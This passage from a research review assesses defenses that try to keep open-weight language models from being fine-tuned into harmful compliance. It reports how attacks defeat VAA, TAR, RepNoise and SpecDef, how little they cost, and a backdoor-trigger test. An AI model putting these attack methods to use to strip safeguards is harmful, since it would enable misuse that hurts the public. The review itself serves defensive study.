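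The defenses also delayed the rise in harmfulness less than the length of the attack might suggest. In most of the hardened models, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

Unlike RepNoise, none of the six methods is designed to remove harmful information, so they use only three of the four loss templates. According to Zloczower and colleagues, each of the six protects a model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack, and more training moves the model beyond that protection. An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that the model may not need to move far. They trained an ordinary safety-trained model on harmful data with a penalty for moving away from its starting weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. A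 defense that keeps a model close to its starting weights can therefore fail even when the distance hardly changes.

#### The exception

With VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment), Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA first runs a trial attack on the model to find which safety examples it forgets and which it remembers. It then trains on both groups under small, unfavorable changes to the weights, giving more emphasis to whichever group the model currently handles worse. If the loss is 0.2 on the remembered examples and 0.8 on the forgotten ones, VAA would concentrate on the forgotten ones, while an ordinary average would treat both groups alike.

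The table shows this run and three others, all at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average accuracy on four tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Ability at release | Ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

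Zephyr scored 0.664 without a defense, so VAA removed more than a third of its score before any attack. The loss of ability is larger than this suggests, because guessing would score at least 0.25 on most of these questions. The lost ability may also explain some of the low harmfulness, since StrongREJECT rates how useful an answer is. *TamperBench* found this effect in small models. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 for harmfulness and the largest 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smallest gave vaguer and less convincing answers.

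VAA didn't protect the other three models nearly as well, and Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one seed, so the Zephyr result might not repeat. They also can't tell whether Zephyr's protection would survive a longer attack. Their experiment leaves out several methods a developer might consider, including RepNoise, TAR and SEAM.

### A 2026 method that claims more

*Safety Anchor* proposes a defense called Safety Bottleneck Regularization. According to the paper's plain-language summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, a model with this defense "remains safe no matter how its internal settings are altered."

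The method starts from the last step of the computation. A language model turns its input into a final vector of activations, h, and scores each possible next word t by multiplying h by that word's own fixed vector:

score(t) = h · wₜ

Many different changes to the earlier layers can make a model compliant, but all of them have to change h before the model will begin its answer with "Sure" instead of a refusal. The provider therefore picks a few harmful questions as anchors and records h for each one in the original model. During fine-tuning, it penalizes any movement away from those records:

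L = L_user + λ · average over anchors of ‖h_now − h_original‖²

If h for a single anchor moved from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the squared distance would be 5. With the default λ of 50, the penalty would add 250 to the loss, far more than fitting a few harmful examples could subtract.

In the film-review test where Booster and Vaccine failed, the harmful score was 5.8% and accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.6% for undefended training. One anchor worked about as well as eight. To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured h for 100 unfamiliar harmful questions and found that all lay close to the anchor, while film reviews lay much farther away. When they applied the penalty to an earlier layer, the later layers compensated for it and the harmful score stayed above 50%. When the attacker planted a backdoor, the method kept the harmful score to 4.7% on prompts containing the trigger, compared with 65.7%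 without a defense.

These results come from fairly little training. The main tests ran for about 625 steps on 1,000 examples, of which 5 to 30% were harmful, and the longest ran for 50 passes, or roughly 1,560 steps. With 10% harmful data, the model in the longest test saw harmful examples about 5,000 times. In Zloczower and colleagues' attack, the model saw them 27,000 times, with no harmless data in between. Lu and colleagues report no test of the defense on purely harmful data, and all of their main tests used LoRA with one low learning rate. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't stop jailbreaks.

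A fine-tuning service has good reason to try the penalty, since it added only about 7% to training time. The protection doesn't extend to open weights, because whoever runs the training can leave the penalty out.

### Does hardening still raise an attacker's costs?

Supporters of hardening can accept all of these results and still argue that imperfect protection is useful, as it is with safes. Qi and colleagues mention a rating for burglary-resistant safes certifying that an expert with common tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. A hardened model might deserve a similar rating. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* predicts that the whole problem will come down to cost once attackers have AI models to help with the engineering, and describes the present barriers as "frighteningly low."

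In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used several methods to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, then counted the training steps an attacker needed to restore it. The baseline is ELM, an ordinary unlearning method. The final WMDP-Bio accuracy is in parentheses.

| Method | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
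|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 steps (0.61) | 33 steps (0.64) | 23 steps (0.62) |
| RepNoise | 510 steps (0.47) | 40 steps (0.63) | 30 steps (0.63) |
| TAR | 510 steps (0.31) | 126 steps (0.61) | 66 steps (0.64) |

TAR held the score near the guessing level for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, apparently the longest run in the study. At ten times that rate, an attacker needed 66 steps to raise it, about three times as many as with ELM. TAR does delay an attack, but the attacker can shorten the delay by raising the learning rate. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, had reported resistance to hundreds of steps.

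The delay costs an attacker very little money. Suppose a training step takes two seconds on a GPU that rents for $4 an hour, roughly the rate in Maiwald and colleagues' cost estimates. TAR's 43 extra steps would then cost about 10 cents, and all 3,375 steps of Zloczower and colleagues' attack would cost less than $8. Even a full *TamperBench* search, with 40 trials of 1,024 steps each, would cost about $90, not counting the scoring of results. The harmful examples in both studies came from public datasets. Skill is a larger obstacle than computing time, but Qi and colleagues broke both defenses with standard software and repeated runs.

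An attack on open weights also has to succeed only once, because whoever removes a model's refusals can share the result, and others can misuse it without repeating the work. Someone who finds one model too hard to break can download another, so the difficulty of misuse in general depends on the easiest capable model available, even if a developer has made their own model harder to misuse.

#### Could a developer build in a much longer delay?

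Rosati and colleagues tried to do so with a method called SpecDef. They start from a standard result about how many steps the best simple optimizer needs:

steps ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, ε is how close the attacker needs to get, and L is the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step the attacker can safely take. Multiplying L by 10,000 makes the attack about 100 times as long.

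SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, if a model has a single weight that multiplies its input by 2, the developer could replace it with two weights in a row, 200 and 0.01, and get the same output. A change of 0.001 in the second weight then has the same effect as a change of 0.2 in the original one, so training must take far smaller steps to stay stable. If the developer raises the curvature far enough, these steps become too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. Making the change takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

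Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who knows enough about their defense can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down. They conclude that stronger protection will have to work in some other way.

Hardening a model against fine-tuning offers little protection if attackers have an easier way around its safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at ICML 2026, argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. But the attack of this kind in *TamperBench* took seven to eight times as much computing as fine-tuning and did comparatively little harm to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

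#### Lost ability as a cost

The other half of the argument is that an attacker may end up with a worse model, and some of Zloczower and colleagues' runs support it. Qwen3 with VAA finished with an ability score of 0.255, roughly the level of guessing, so the attack had destroyed much of what the attacker wanted. But the model's harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in that run, and an attacker who watched both scores could have stopped at a better point. Zephyr with CTRAP, which is designed to make a model collapse, became about as harmful as an undefended Llama 3.1 while losing only 0.073 in ability. Llama 2 with Vaccine became more capable during the attack.

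In the clearest successes, TAR in *TamperBench* and VAA on Zephyr, the model had lost most of its ability before the attack began. That loss affects every honest user of the model. Both attackers and honest users can choose a different model, so a developer has little reason to release such a weakened one.

#### Who the delay does stop

The argument that hardening helps by raising the effort needed to break a model is much stronger when the person training the model isn't trying to break it. A careless firm won't run 40 trials, repeat a failed attack with new seeds or study how the defense works. Qi and colleagues count protection against accidental safety loss as progress, provided that developers don't present it as security against attackers. Rosati and colleagues make the same distinction.

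The evidence is mixed even when users fine-tune on harmless data. In *TamperBench*, CRL, which groups a model's representations of harmful prompts together, lowered the average harmfulness of models fine-tuned on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26, but had no effect on average against malicious attacks. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A developer who hardens a model for careless users should therefore test it by fine-tuning it on harmless data like theirs, as well as on harmful examples.
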